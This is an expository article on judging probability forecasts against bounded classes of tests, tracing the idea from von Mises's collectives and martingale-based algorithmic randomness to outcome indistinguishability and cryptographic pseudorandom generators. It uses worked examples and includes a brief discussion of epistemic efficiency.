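# Calibration and indistinguishability relative to bounded classes of tests

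## Predictors, tests and limited testers

Probability forecasts are common in medicine, lending, meteorology and machine learning, but the probabilities themselves can't be observed. For example, we see only once whether a particular patient survives five years, which doesn't reveal how likely survival was. Several fields therefore judge a forecaster by a fixed set of tests. The forecaster counts as good relative to that set if no test in it detects an error in the forecasts, distinguishes real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the forecast probabilities, or yields a betting strategy that reliably profits at the forecaster's odds. The set usually contains only tests that a computer can finish in reasonable time, so a forecaster that passes them all may still fail a larger set.

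The idea first appeared in attempts to define a random sequence of coin tosses, which began in 1919. It appeared again in cryptography, in the statistics of weather forecasting, in the theory of markets for mathematical statements and, since 2018, in research on the fairness of prediction algorithms.

### Predictors and true probabilities

Each case has an input x, which describes the case, and an outcome y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In weather forecasting, x might hold today's pressure, humidity and date, and y records whether it rains tomorrow. A *predictor* p is a function that gives each input x an estimate p(x) of the probability that y will be 1. The *true probability* p*(x) is the actual probability that y will be 1 under the process that produces the outcomes, which is customarily called "Nature". If p*(x) is 0.3 and p(x) is 0.5, the predictor is off by 0.2 on that input.

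None of this requires outcomes to be random. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, allow p* to be 0 or 1 on every input, and point out that one cannot tell from a record of outcomes whether it is. If descriptions are coarse and a thousand patients share the same age bracket and tumour shape, the fraction who survive is a sensible reading of "the probability". But a modern system may receive a whole genome or a full browsing history, so that each input occurs only once and there is no such fraction to compute. Comparing p with p* directly is then impossible, so p has to be judged by other standards.

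### Calibration

A predictor is *calibrated* if, for every value v that it uses, a fraction v of the cases given probability v turn out yes. For example, over 100 days, 40 of them wet, one predictor gives a 60% chance of rain to 50 days, of which 30 are wet, and 20% to the other 50, of which 10 are wet. It is calibrated, as are a predictor that gives 40% every day and one that gives 100% to the 40 wet days and 0% to the rest. But their mean squared errors, the averages of (y − p(x))², are 0.20, 0.24 and 0, respectively.

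In their survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) note that a predictor that always gives the average and one that gives the true probability are both perfectly calibrated, although any reasonable measure of loss would distinguish them. Two calibrated predictors can give 60% and 40% for the same day without contradiction, because each figure describes a different group of days.

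Calibration makes forecasts usable. In the survey's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. If the probability of rain is p, the expected loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9 × p without it. These are equal at p = 0.1, so someone who knew the true probabilities would carry the umbrella when the chance of rain was 10% or more. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, and can calculate the expected loss by treating the forecast as the true probability.

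### Tests, distinguishers and advantage

The *test class* is the fixed set of procedures that the tester may run. In the literature on forecasting, a test typically reads a record of forecasts and outcomes and accepts or rejects the forecaster. Here such a procedure is a *pass/fail forecast test*. Cryptography supplied a different instrument, the *distinguisher*, which receives an input together with an outcome and outputs yes or no. Sometimes the outcome is real. Sometimes it is simulated: a coin that lands 1 with probability p(x) replaces what Nature did. The distinguisher's *advantage* is the gap between its two rates of yes:

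advantage = | Pr[yes on real data] − Pr[yes on simulated data] |

The tester chooses a tolerance ε, and the predictor passes if no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε. Dwork and colleagues named this condition outcome indistinguishability.

Suppose it rains on 30% of all days but on 50% of days in the wet season, which makes up a tenth of the year. A predictor outputs 0.3 every day, and a distinguisher outputs yes when the day is in the wet season and it rains. The probability of a yes is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 on real data and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 on simulated data, so the advantage is 0.02. The predictor's error within the wet season is 0.2, but the advantage is smaller because it equals that error multiplied by the season's share of the year. With ε = 0.05 this predictor would pass, so a tester who cares about small groups needs a small ε.

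With a distinguisher, only the gap between its rates of yes on simulated and real data matters. Dwork and colleagues warn against reading a yes as a good mark. That reading fits a pass/fail test, where a forecaster wants to be accepted as often as possible. Suppose a distinguisher outputs yes whenever it rains, and the predictor forecasts rain with certainty every day. If it rains on 30% of real days, the rate of yes is 100% on simulated data and 30% on real data, and the 70-point excess counts against the predictor.

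Calibration fits the same scheme if the distinguisher sees the prediction p(x) and the outcome but not the input. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pair (prediction, outcome) has the same distribution on real and simulated data, so no such distinguisher has an advantage, however much computing power it has. The constant forecast of 30% is calibrated over the year, so the wet-season distinguisher needed the date to tell real data from simulated data.

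### What "efficient" means

Test classes usually limit computation. One way is to limit the size of a *circuit*, a fixed wiring of elementary gates (AND, OR, NOT) that turns input bits into an output bit. Its size is the number of gates, so all circuits of at most a million gates form a well-defined test class. A program that runs for t steps using s bits of memory corresponds to a circuit of size roughly t × s, which makes circuit size a reasonable measure of computational effort.

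*Polynomial time* instead limits how fast the number of steps grows. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second about forty trillion years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the contrast with two tasks. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, or about 2,000 for 400-digit numbers. Finding the prime factors of one 400-digit number by trying possible divisors up to its square root could take 10²⁰⁰ attempts. Much faster factoring methods exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, or proved that there is none.

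Theorists call polynomial-time procedures "efficient". The convention is crude, since it includes procedures with a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and excludes some exponential-time procedures that would be quick at any practical size. It is useful because an efficient procedure that calls another efficient procedure remains efficient, so a tester can combine permitted tests without leaving the class.

### Epistemic efficiency

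*Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives a related informal definition that uses "efficient" in the economist's sense, unrelated to running time. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within a domain, when "you cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates". For example, a superintelligence estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star will not get the number exactly right, but you should not expect to be able to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led you to that correction was also available to the superintelligence, which would already have made it.

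The stock market is the model here. Share prices can turn out badly wrong and correct sharply, yet hardly anyone can reliably predict which way a heavily traded share will move over the next month. The market can be efficient despite these large errors, because observers cannot tell in advance which way to bet. The formal theory of such markets uses a related condition, inexploitability, which concerns traders' profits.

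Anyone who names a direction of error is in effect proposing a test. "Its forecasts are too low in the wet season" specifies a group and a sign, and the wet-season distinguisher checks exactly that. So epistemic efficiency relative to an observer roughly means passing every test that the observer can think of and carry out. The match is only rough because the Arbital page fixes no test class and no ε. In either version, the property depends on the observer as well as the predictor. For example, a share price may be efficient relative to the public but quite predictable to a director who has seen next week's accounts.

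Commenters on the page dispute how widely the idea applies. One objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on it, because being efficient relative to people means being smarter than they are in every way, and the systems under discussion are smarter only in some ways. The reply concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. Another commenter offers a proof that a superintelligence must be efficient: it corrects any bias it knows of, and it predicts its own remaining errors better than people can, so people can never predict an error that it hasn't corrected. The second premise is very close to the conclusion. Even if the proof is right, it shows only that strength implies efficiency, and the converse fails in a simple case.

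### The hidden-rule example

Suppose a deterministic rule f assigns outcome 1 to half of the inputs and 0 to the other half, and no permitted test can guess its value noticeably better than a coin flip. Dwork and colleagues use this case to introduce their definition. Predictor A outputs 1/2 on every input x. Predictor B outputs f(x), so it is always right.

B passes every test, permitted or not, because its simulated outcomes are the real ones. For A there is something to prove. Let T be any permitted test, with T(x, y) equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. On real data T receives (x, f(x)), and on data simulated from A it receives x with a fair coin flip. Writing E for the average over inputs, the difference between the two rates of yes comes to

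E[(f(x) − 1/2) × T(x, 1)] − E[(f(x) − 1/2) × T(x, 0)].

With the outcome slot fixed, T(x, 1) and T(x, 0) are each a procedure for guessing f(x) from x. Each of the two averages equals half the difference between the corresponding guess's accuracy and 50%. If no permitted guess's accuracy differs from 50% by more than δ, the advantage of T is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ, so A passes every permitted test whenever ε is at least δ. This remains true if the tests can read A's predictions, since the prediction is always 1/2.

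Rules of this kind exist. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 bits, and a rule gives outcome 1 to a randomly chosen half of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average deviates from its expected value, the chance that a given circuit guesses the rule with an accuracy more than 0.001 away from 50% is below one in 2^(10²³). There are fewer than 2^(10⁸) circuits of a million gates or less, so the chances added over all of them are still negligible. For almost every such rule, then, every circuit in the class has an accuracy within 0.001 of 50%. However, B would need a table of about 10³⁰ entries to store the rule. B could instead compute a rule quickly with a secret key that the testers lack, but this depends on the unproved assumptions of cryptography.

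Both predictors pass, then, and both are calibrated. Their mean squared errors are 0.25 and 0. Nor does A's error give the game away. Gopalan and Hu recall that squared error splits into two parts, the predictor's distance from p* and the randomness in Nature:

E[(y − p(x))²] = E[(p(x) − p*(x))²] + E[(y − p*(x))²]

If the outcomes were real coin flips, all of A's 0.25 error would come from chance (0 + 0.25), and A would be the best possible predictor. Under the hidden rule, the error comes entirely from A's ignorance (0.25 + 0). A tester who sees only the total cannot distinguish these two cases.

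What a test can detect depends heavily on what it may read. A predictor that always outputs the opposite of B's answer is wrong on every input, with a mean squared error of 1. Yet its simulated outcomes look as random as the real ones, and no permitted test that reads only inputs and outcomes can distinguish the two with an advantage above 2δ. A test that also reads the predictions can detect the error immediately, because none of the cases given probability 1 turn out yes.

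A fails in much the same way when the tester has access to B. Consider the test "does the outcome match B's answer?" On real data it always outputs yes. On data simulated from A it outputs yes half the time, so its advantage is 1/2. Over twenty independent cases, simulated outcomes would all match B only about once in a million trials. The original class did not include this test, because running it without B requires computing f. With access to B, the test takes a single comparison, so the class now includes it and A fails, although A has not changed. Dwork and colleagues conclude from a related result that auditors of risk-scoring software should be able to query the software as well as read its past predictions.

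A tester without that access returns the same verdict on A and B, even though A carries no information about any particular case and B carries all of it. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can pass without being close to p*. What does a pass show about a predictor that can compute things its testers cannot?

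## Random sequences and limited gamblers, 1919 to 1997

The oldest setting for this question is tossing a fair coin. The predictor gives every toss a probability of 1/2, whatever came before, and Nature supplies one infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The sequence counts as random relative to a class of tests if the predictor passes every test in the class on that sequence. The first tests mathematicians tried only counted frequencies and turned out to be too weak.

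### Collectives

The mathematician Richard von Mises proposed in 1919 that probability theory should study infinite sequences of outcomes that he called *collectives*. Bienvenu and Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, set out his two axioms. The share of ones among the first N terms must approach a limit as N grows, and the share of ones in every infinite subsequence picked out by a *selection rule* must approach the same limit. A selection rule determines whether to include a term based only on the earlier terms. It may take, for example, every term whose position is a prime number, or every term that follows a 1. The share of ones in the alternating sequence 010101… approaches 1/2, but the sequence isn't a collective because its even positions contain only ones. Von Mises thought experience confirmed that collectives exist, because thousands of people had invented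 systems for beating the casino and all had failed in the long run.

Von Mises's early papers put no clear limit on selection rules, and without a limit there are no interesting collectives. If a sequence has infinitely many ones and S is the set of their positions, then "select the positions in S" is a legitimate rule, because it can be applied without looking at the term in question, and it selects only ones. The rule exists as a mathematical function even though nobody could have known S beforehand.

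In the 1930s Abraham Wald removed the difficulty by fixing a countable family of rules, one that can be written as a numbered list. If the tosses are fair, the terms that any one rule selects are also fair tosses, so their frequency of ones approaches 1/2 with probability 1. Each rule fails with probability zero, and countably many zero probabilities add up to zero, so almost every sequence satisfies all the rules. In 1940 Alonzo Church supplied a natural list by admitting exactly the rules that a computer program can carry out.

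### Ville's theorem

In 1939 Jean Ville showed that no such list is enough. For any countable family of selection rules, there is a sequence in which the frequency of ones approaches 1/2 in every infinite subsequence the rules select, yet the running share of ones in the whole sequence never falls below 1/2. With fair tosses, by contrast, the lead switches between ones and zeros infinitely often with probability 1. *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, by Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, gives a short proof with 0 and 1 exchanged.

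The construction is easy for a finite family. Put two positions in the same group if exactly the same rules select them, and fill each group with alternating bits 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. Suppose the family contains "select everything" and "select the terms that follow a 1". Only the rule "select everything" takes the first term, which therefore gets its group's first bit, 1. Both rules take the second term, because it follows a 1, and it gets the first bit of a different group, again 1. The third term also follows a 1 and gets 0. The fourth follows a 0, so it belongs with the first term and gets 0. The pattern then repeats:

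1100 1100 1100 …

The terms that follow a 1 are 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so both rules give a frequency of 1/2. Zeros never outnumber ones, because each 0 comes after a matching 1 in its group. A rule that selects every fourth term would give a different frequency, but adding that rule to the family leads to a different sequence. For infinite families, Lieb and colleagues add later rules gradually, so that each group has time to balance.

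A gambler can nevertheless profit from any sequence in which zeros never outnumber ones at any point. The gambler starts with $1, bets at even odds and never borrows. Let D be the number of ones so far minus the number of zeros. If D grows without bound, the gambler can stake $1 on a 1 at every toss. The capital is then always 1 + D dollars, so it never runs out and grows without bound. Otherwise, from some toss onwards, D never drops below a certain value d but keeps returning to it. Whenever D equals d after that, the next bit must be 1, so the gambler can safely stake everything and double the money. In the sequence 1100 1100…, d is 0 and the capital doubles every four tosses, reaching $1,024 after forty.

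The gambler doesn't know whether D grows without bound, or what d and T are. But there are only countably many possibilities, so the gambler can split the initial dollar among the corresponding strategies, giving 50 cents to one, 25 cents to another, and so on. No part can fall below zero, so if any part grows without bound, the total does too.

Frequency tests miss this because they detect only large gains. A selection rule is like a gambler who bets $1 on each chosen toss, can run up any debt, and succeeds only if the profit grows in proportion to the number of bets. If the profit grows only like the square root of that number, the frequency still approaches 1/2. Betting tests detect everything that frequency tests detect. Suppose 60% of the terms selected by some rule are ones. A gambler who bets a fifth of the current capital on 1 each time multiplies the starting capital by 1.2⁶⁰⁰ ×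 0.8⁴⁰⁰, or more than 500 million, after 1,000 selected terms.

### Martingales

Ville called a betting strategy of this kind a *martingale*. It is a function d that gives the gambler's capital d(w), never negative, after each finite string w of outcomes. Fair odds mean that the present capital is the average of the two possible next ones:

d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1)) / 2

A martingale *succeeds* on an infinite sequence if its capital along the sequence has no upper bound. Ville proved that a gambler facing fair tosses has a chance of at most 1/C of ever multiplying the initial capital by C, so the set of sequences on which a given martingale succeeds has probability zero. He also proved the converse, that for every set of sequences with probability zero, some martingale succeeds on every sequence in the set. The choice of a class of gamblers therefore determines which improbable events count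 as evidence against the predictor. If every martingale is allowed, von Mises's difficulty returns, because any single sequence has probability zero and some martingale bets on exactly that sequence.

William Feller, reviewing one of Ville's first papers, wrote that Ville, for unfathomable reasons, wanted to replace selection rules with martingales. Church could have built his 1940 definition on computable martingales, but he kept to selection rules.

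### Martin-Löf and Schnorr

In 1966 Per Martin-Löf, a Swedish mathematician who had studied in Moscow with Andrei Kolmogorov, published a definition of randomness based on tests rather than bets. A *Martin-Löf test* is a program that, given a number m, lists finite strings such that the probability that a sequence of fair coin tosses begins with at least one of them is at most 2⁻ᵐ. A sequence fails the test if, for every m, it begins with a string on the m-th list. For example, if the m-th list contains only the string of m zeros, the all-zero sequence fails. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if it fails no such test. There are only countably many programs, so almost every sequence is Martin-Löf random. Martin-Löf also found a universal test, which every non-random sequence fails.

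Claus-Peter Schnorr, a German mathematician, restated Martin-Löf's definition in terms of betting in a 1971 book. A sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when no *lower semicomputable* martingale succeeds on it. A program for such a martingale produces rising estimates that converge to the gambler's capital, without indicating how close each estimate is. Schnorr found this unnatural, since there is no evident reason to allow approximation from below but not from above. He therefore considered martingales that a program can compute to any precision. Sequences on which none of these succeeds are now called *computably random*.

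He also considered a weaker requirement that depends on how fast the gambler wins. A martingale succeeds at a computable pace if its capital exceeds h(n) for infinitely many n, where h is some computable function that never decreases and grows without bound. A sequence is *Schnorr random* if no computable martingale succeeds on it at a computable pace. In terms of tests, a program must be able to compute the probability of each list to any desired precision, whereas Martin-Löf requires only an upper bound.

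Martin-Löf randomness implies computable randomness, which implies Schnorr randomness, and neither implication reverses. The definitions disagree only on unusual sequences, which Nies, Stephan and Terwijn showed must be "high", a technical condition that no computable sequence meets. *On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (2018) points out that a sequence can be Schnorr random and still violate one of Church's selection rules. Schnorr counts a gambler's profit only if it keeps up with some computable schedule, and a rule may select terms so rarely that the resulting profit falls behind every such schedule.

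Under *Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness*, a computable gambler chooses which unread bit to bet on next, and may look at a later bit before betting on an earlier one. Whether such gamblers can match Martin-Löf's tests, which would make the two notions of randomness equivalent, was a long-standing open question until November 2026, when Liu and Meng (2026) proved in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness* that Martin-Löf randomness is strictly stronger.

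Liu and Meng's introduction illustrates the difference with three bits that are fair except that their sum must be even. Anyone who has seen all three can check the sum. A gambler can also read two of them without betting, work out the third and double the money by betting on it. To do this, the gambler must know which three bits belong together while one is still unread. Liu and Meng hide systems of such equations in infinitely many separate blocks of the sequence, chosen so that computable gamblers stake too little on the predictable bits to grow rich.

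A Martin-Löf test doesn't need to find the right equations in time, because it can list the solutions of every candidate system. There are 1,024 programs ten bits long, so they describe at most 1,024 systems. If each system has 30 independent equations, fair tosses satisfy a given system with probability 2⁻³⁰, and at least one system with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. So some departures from chance can be recognized afterwards even though no computable gambler can exploit them. This shortfall has limits, because Petrović (2026) shows in *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* that certain computable rules extract a Martin-Löf random subsequence from every Kolmogorov–Loveland random sequence. The paper still treats as open whether the two kinds of randomness are the same.

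### Gamblers with limited time

A computable gambler may still need longer than the age of the universe to decide on one bet. Von Mises had come close to a more practical notion of randomness in 1919, when he remarked that the fifth digits in a table of logarithms of the numbers 1 to 10,000 look roughly like a collective. Since logarithms are computable, a program can select only the zeros among these digits, so the digits look random only when tested with simpler rules. In his book, Schnorr also considered limits on computing resources, partly to understand sequences that look random even though a program generates them.

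Jack Lutz, an American computer scientist, developed the general theory in work published in 1992. *Random Permutations in Computational Complexity* (2025) describes his approach as placing computability and complexity constraints on the martingales in Ville's theorem. A martingale d runs in time t(n) if a program computes d(w) in at most t(n) steps for every string w of length n. A sequence is *t(n)-random* if no martingale that runs in time t(n) succeeds on it, and *polynomial-time random* if no polynomial-time martingale does. Terwijn remarks in *Computability and Measure* (1998) that such a definition provides a parameter we can set to suit the purpose, rather than settling what a random sequence is.

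Extra computing time helps a gambler. To prove this, let d be a martingale that runs in time t(n), and build a sequence against it one bit at a time. When the string so far is w, compute d(w0) and d(w1) and append whichever bit gives the smaller value. Since d(w) is the average of the two, the smaller one can't exceed d(w), so the gambler never has more than the initial capital. Calculating the first n bits takes about 2n × t(n) steps. A second gambler with that much time can repeat the calculation, know each bit in advance and double the money at every toss.

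The same method defeats several gamblers at once if we pool their money, because a weighted sum of martingales is again a martingale. Suppose gambler G stakes half of the current capital on 1 at every toss. Gambler H sits out the first toss and then always stakes half on a repeat of the previous bit. Both start with $1, and the pool is the average of their capitals. At each toss we choose the bit that leaves less in the pool:

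| Toss | Pool if 0 | Pool if 1 | Bit chosen | G then holds | H then holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 1.250 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.313 | 0.938 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.281 | 0.344 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 0.234 | 1 | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| 6 | 0.117 | 0.352 | 0 | 0.141 | 0.094 |

A gambler sometimes gains, as H does at toss 4, but the pool never grows, so neither gambler can ever hold more than $2. The ratio of their capitals is the same after toss 6 as after toss 3, so the sequence continues 010 010 010 forever. It is random relative to G and H, but a gambler who always bets on 0 would get rich.

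A time class contains infinitely many gamblers, and any list of programs also includes some that run too long or break the rule of fair odds. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, S and Tiwari, 2026) presents a way to pool them, due to Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn. The i-th program on the list has a weight of 2⁻ⁱ and starts betting only after 2ⁱ tosses, with its capital set to 1 until then. If it exceeds the time limit or breaks the rule, its capital stays fixed from then on. Only about log₂ n programs are active at toss n, so computing the pool takes roughly t(n) × n × log n steps. If the i-th gambler's capital grows without bound, the pool's does too, because it always contains at least 2⁻ⁱ of that capital. A sequence built so that the pool never gains is therefore t(n)-random, although anyone with about n times the pool's running time can predict all of it.

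Ambos-Spies, Terwijn and Zheng (1997), in *Resource bounded randomness and weakly complete problems*, focused on the time limits nᶜ. According to Terwijn, for every c ≥ 1 some sequence is nᶜ-random but not nᶜ⁺¹-random, so these limits form a proper hierarchy. No polynomial-time gambler is therefore the strongest, because another polynomial-time gambler wins on the sequence built to defeat it. Combining all their strategies requires a time limit that grows faster than every polynomial, such as n raised to the power log n. A polynomial-time random sequence cannot itself be computed in polynomial time, since a gambler could then compute each bit and bet on it.

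This gives a version of the hidden-rule example that does not depend on any unproved assumption. The predictor that is always right needs more time than the testers have, but it does not need an enormous table or a secret key. Cryptographers want the opposite for their pseudorandom generators: producing the sequence should take little computation, and testing it should take a lot.

Nandakumar and colleagues also show that for every infinite sequence X, there is a polynomial-time random sequence R from which a program running in only slightly more than polynomial time can recover X. Even if X encodes meaningful text, polynomial-time gamblers do no better on R than on coin tosses. The proof encodes X in blocks, the i-th of which carries i bits of X. By Ville's bound, at most a fraction 1/(1 + 1/i²) of the possible blocks let the pool's capital grow by a factor of 1 + 1/i² or more, so at least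 one block in 1 + i² is safe. For i = 10, a block of 17 bits has 131,072 possible values, of which at least 1,297 are safe, enough for the 1,024 possible ten-bit messages. The allowed growth factors multiply to less than 3.7 over the whole infinite sequence, so the pool's capital stays bounded. The extra bits become a negligible share of each block as i grows. A thousand bits of X need a block of only 1,020 bits.

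### Competing definitions under a time limit

When computation is unlimited, Martin-Löf's tests, lower semicomputable martingales and a suitable measure of compressibility all classify the same sequences as random. The measure is based on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A sequence is random if, for every n, no program much shorter than n bits prints its first n bits.

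The agreement is harder to maintain when computation is limited. *On the notion of infinite pseudorandom sequences* proves that tests and compressibility still match when programs may use only polynomial space (memory), but it leaves the polynomial-time case open and gives evidence that it is difficult. Betting and compressibility are also less closely connected in polynomial time. As *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) recounts, Lutz proved that if no polynomial-space gambler can beat a sequence, then polynomial-space programs can hardly compress it at all. If the sequence is only guaranteed to be unbeatable by polynomial-time gamblers, he proved only that a fast program printing the first n bits must be at least a multiple of log n bits long. For a million bits, log₂ n is about 20, so this bound allows extreme compression.

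Requiring the gambler to win by a deadline also changes which sequences count as random. In the 1990s Yongge Wang adapted Schnorr's requirement to polynomial time, so that the martingale and the schedule for its winnings must both be computable in polynomial time. Sureson, in *Subcomputable Schnorr Randomness*, defines a still weaker version, in which the time when the schedule reaches any given amount must also be computable in polynomial time. Every polynomial-time random sequence is random in this sense, but some computable sequences are random in this sense without being polynomial-time random. Without limits on computation time, only high sequences can be Schnorr random but not computably random. *Sub-computable Boundedness Randomness* (2014) finds a similar gap for polynomial space, where some sequences pass when the gambler must succeed by a stated time but fail Lutz's definition,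 which sets no deadline.

The clearest recent result concerns how random a sequence is, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. One approach is to make the odds worse until no gambler can win. At level s, a bet multiplies the gambler's capital by 2ˢ⁻¹ on average, so s = 1 is a fair game and at s = 1/2 the gambler loses about 29% of their capital per toss. The *polynomial-time dimension* of a sequence is the lowest level down to which polynomial-time gamblers can still succeed. The other approach takes the length of the shortest fast program that prints the first n bits and divides it by n, for large n. The two measures agree for unlimited computation and for polynomial space. In the early 2000s, John Hitchcock and N. V. Vinodchandran asked whether they also agree for polynomial time.

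Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues (2024), in *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, proved that if one-way functions exist, the gap between the two measures can be arbitrarily close to 1. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on nearly all inputs, and modern cryptography assumes that they exist. A fast program can expand a short random key into a much longer sequence, which therefore has a short description. But a polynomial-time gambler has no feasible way to find the key, and so cannot use that description to bet.

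## Pseudorandomness in cryptography, from 1982

In 1982, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali introduced the short random key that no fast gambler can find, and showed how to stretch it into a long run of unpredictable bits. *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits* (Blum and Micali, 1984) explains the idea with a tossed coin. Someone who has to guess while the coin is spinning wins half the time, although the coin's motion determines the result. A pocket calculator doesn't help, because the coin lands before anyone can enter the numbers. With cameras and a very powerful computer, the guesser might win 51% of the time. Blum and Micali conclude that how random an event is depends on the computing resources of whoever is trying to predict it.

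### Generators and negligible advantage

The definitions in the previous section apply to one infinite sequence. They don't carry over to a single finite string, because a trivial test can store that string and accept nothing else. Cryptographers therefore test a procedure that can produce many strings. A *pseudorandom generator* is a deterministic polynomial-time program G that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a longer one. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, require that every polynomial-time distinguisher have only a *negligible* advantage in telling G's outputs from coin tosses, meaning that for every power c, the advantage falls below 1/nᶜ once the seed length n is large enough. In the terms used so far, the generator takes Nature's place, the predictor gives every bit a probability of 1/2, and the coin tosses are the simulated outcomes.

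An advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but an advantage of 1/n¹⁰ is not. The definition separates the two cases because a tester can repeat a test on fresh outputs. About 1/ε² repetitions turn an advantage of ε into near certainty, so an advantage of 1/n¹⁰ needs about n²⁰ repetitions, which is still polynomial in n. No polynomial number of repetitions is enough if the advantage is negligible.

A tester with unlimited time can distinguish any generator's outputs from coin tosses. If a generator G stretches 100 bits to 1,000, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A test that tries every seed and outputs yes when it finds a match accepts all of G's outputs, and accepts a string of coin tosses with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. Levin notes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that showing such an output to be non-random in Kolmogorov's sense may require the same search.

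Older generators had to pass only a standard list of statistical tests. A *linear congruential generator* computes each number from the last by multiplying by a, adding b and taking the remainder on division by m. With well-chosen values it passes many such tests, but its output can be predicted. Suppose m is known to be 101 and the first three numbers are 7, 38 and 92. The successive differences are 31 and 54, so 31 × a must leave remainder 54 on division by 101, which gives a = 5. Then b = 38 − 35 = 3, and the next number is the remainder of 5 × 92 + 3 = 463, which is 59. Blum and Micali cite a proof by Plumstead that such sequences are predictable even when a, b and m are all secret.

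Kalai (2025), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, describes an encryption scheme in which two people share a short seed for the generator G, and the sender flips each message bit where G's output has a 1. If true coin tosses replaced G's output, an eavesdropper would learn nothing about the message. An eavesdropper who learns something from the real scheme can therefore be used as a test to distinguish G's output from coin tosses.

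### Yao's theorem

Blum and Micali had required their generator to pass only the *next-bit test*, in which an efficient program sees the first bits of the output and tries to guess the next one with probability noticeably above 1/2. This is close to the gambler's task in the previous section. In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that efficient tests that read the whole string are no more powerful. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali note in *How to Construct Random Functions* that Yao's paper explicitly states only the harder half of the equivalence, that a generator passing the next-bit test passes every polynomial-time test.

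The easy half turns a predictor into a distinguisher. Suppose a program guesses the next bit correctly with probability 1/2 + δ. The distinguisher runs this program and outputs yes if the guess matches the actual bit. On coin tosses, the guess matches with probability 1/2, so the distinguisher's advantage is δ.

The harder half uses the *hybrid argument*. Suppose G produces 1,000 bits, and a distinguisher D outputs yes on 60% of G's outputs but on 50% of strings of coin tosses. Let Hᵢ be a string whose first i bits come from G and whose remaining bits are coin tosses. H₀ is all coin tosses, and H₁₀₀₀ is a complete output of G. Let qᵢ be the probability that D outputs yes on Hᵢ. This probability rises from q₀ = 0.5 to q₁₀₀₀ = 0.6 over 1,000 steps, so at least one step adds 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001 or more.

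Suppose this happens between H₄₁₆ and H₄₁₇, which differ only in whether bit 417 comes from G or from a coin. A predictor for bit 417 takes the first 416 bits of G's output, tosses a coin r for bit 417, and fills the remaining 583 places with more coin tosses. It then runs D on the result. If D outputs yes, the predictor guesses r, and otherwise it guesses the opposite of r.

Let a be D's rate of yes when r happens to equal the true bit, and b its rate when r is wrong. Each case occurs half the time, and the predictor succeeds in the first when D outputs yes and in the second when D outputs no:

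Pr[correct guess] = a/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

Since q₄₁₇ = a and q₄₁₆ = (a + b)/2, the difference q₄₁₇ − q₄₁₆ is also (a − b)/2, so the predictor is right with probability at least 0.5001. In Arora and Barak's general statement of the theorem, if no predictor of about twice the tests' size guesses the next bit of an m-bit output with probability above 1/2 + ε/m, then the tests distinguish that output from uniformly random bits with advantage at most ε.

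Dividing by m doesn't affect the definition, because a non-negligible advantage is still non-negligible after division by a polynomial. But it matters for generators of a fixed size, because a tester needs roughly a hundred strings to notice an advantage of 0.1 and roughly a hundred million predictions to notice an edge of 0.0001. Fefferman, Shaltiel and colleagues (2010) look for ways to avoid this loss in *On beating the hybrid argument*.

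Some infinite sequences depart from chance in ways that can be recognized afterwards but that no computable gambler can exploit. Yao's theorem shows that this can't happen with generators and polynomial-time tests. If such a test can distinguish a generator's output from random bits, a predictor can use the test to guess the next bit better than chance. It does this by filling in the rest of the string with coin tosses and running the test on the result.

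### Pseudorandom functions

A generator produces one long string, whereas the hidden-rule example needs a rule that gives an outcome for every possible input. Goldreich and colleagues published a construction of such rules in 1986. Writing down a random function from 100-bit strings to 100-bit strings takes a table of about 1.3 × 10³² bits, but a *pseudorandom function* needs only a 100-bit key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, but a polynomial-time tester without the key can't distinguish it from a random table, even after seeing its values at inputs the tester chooses.

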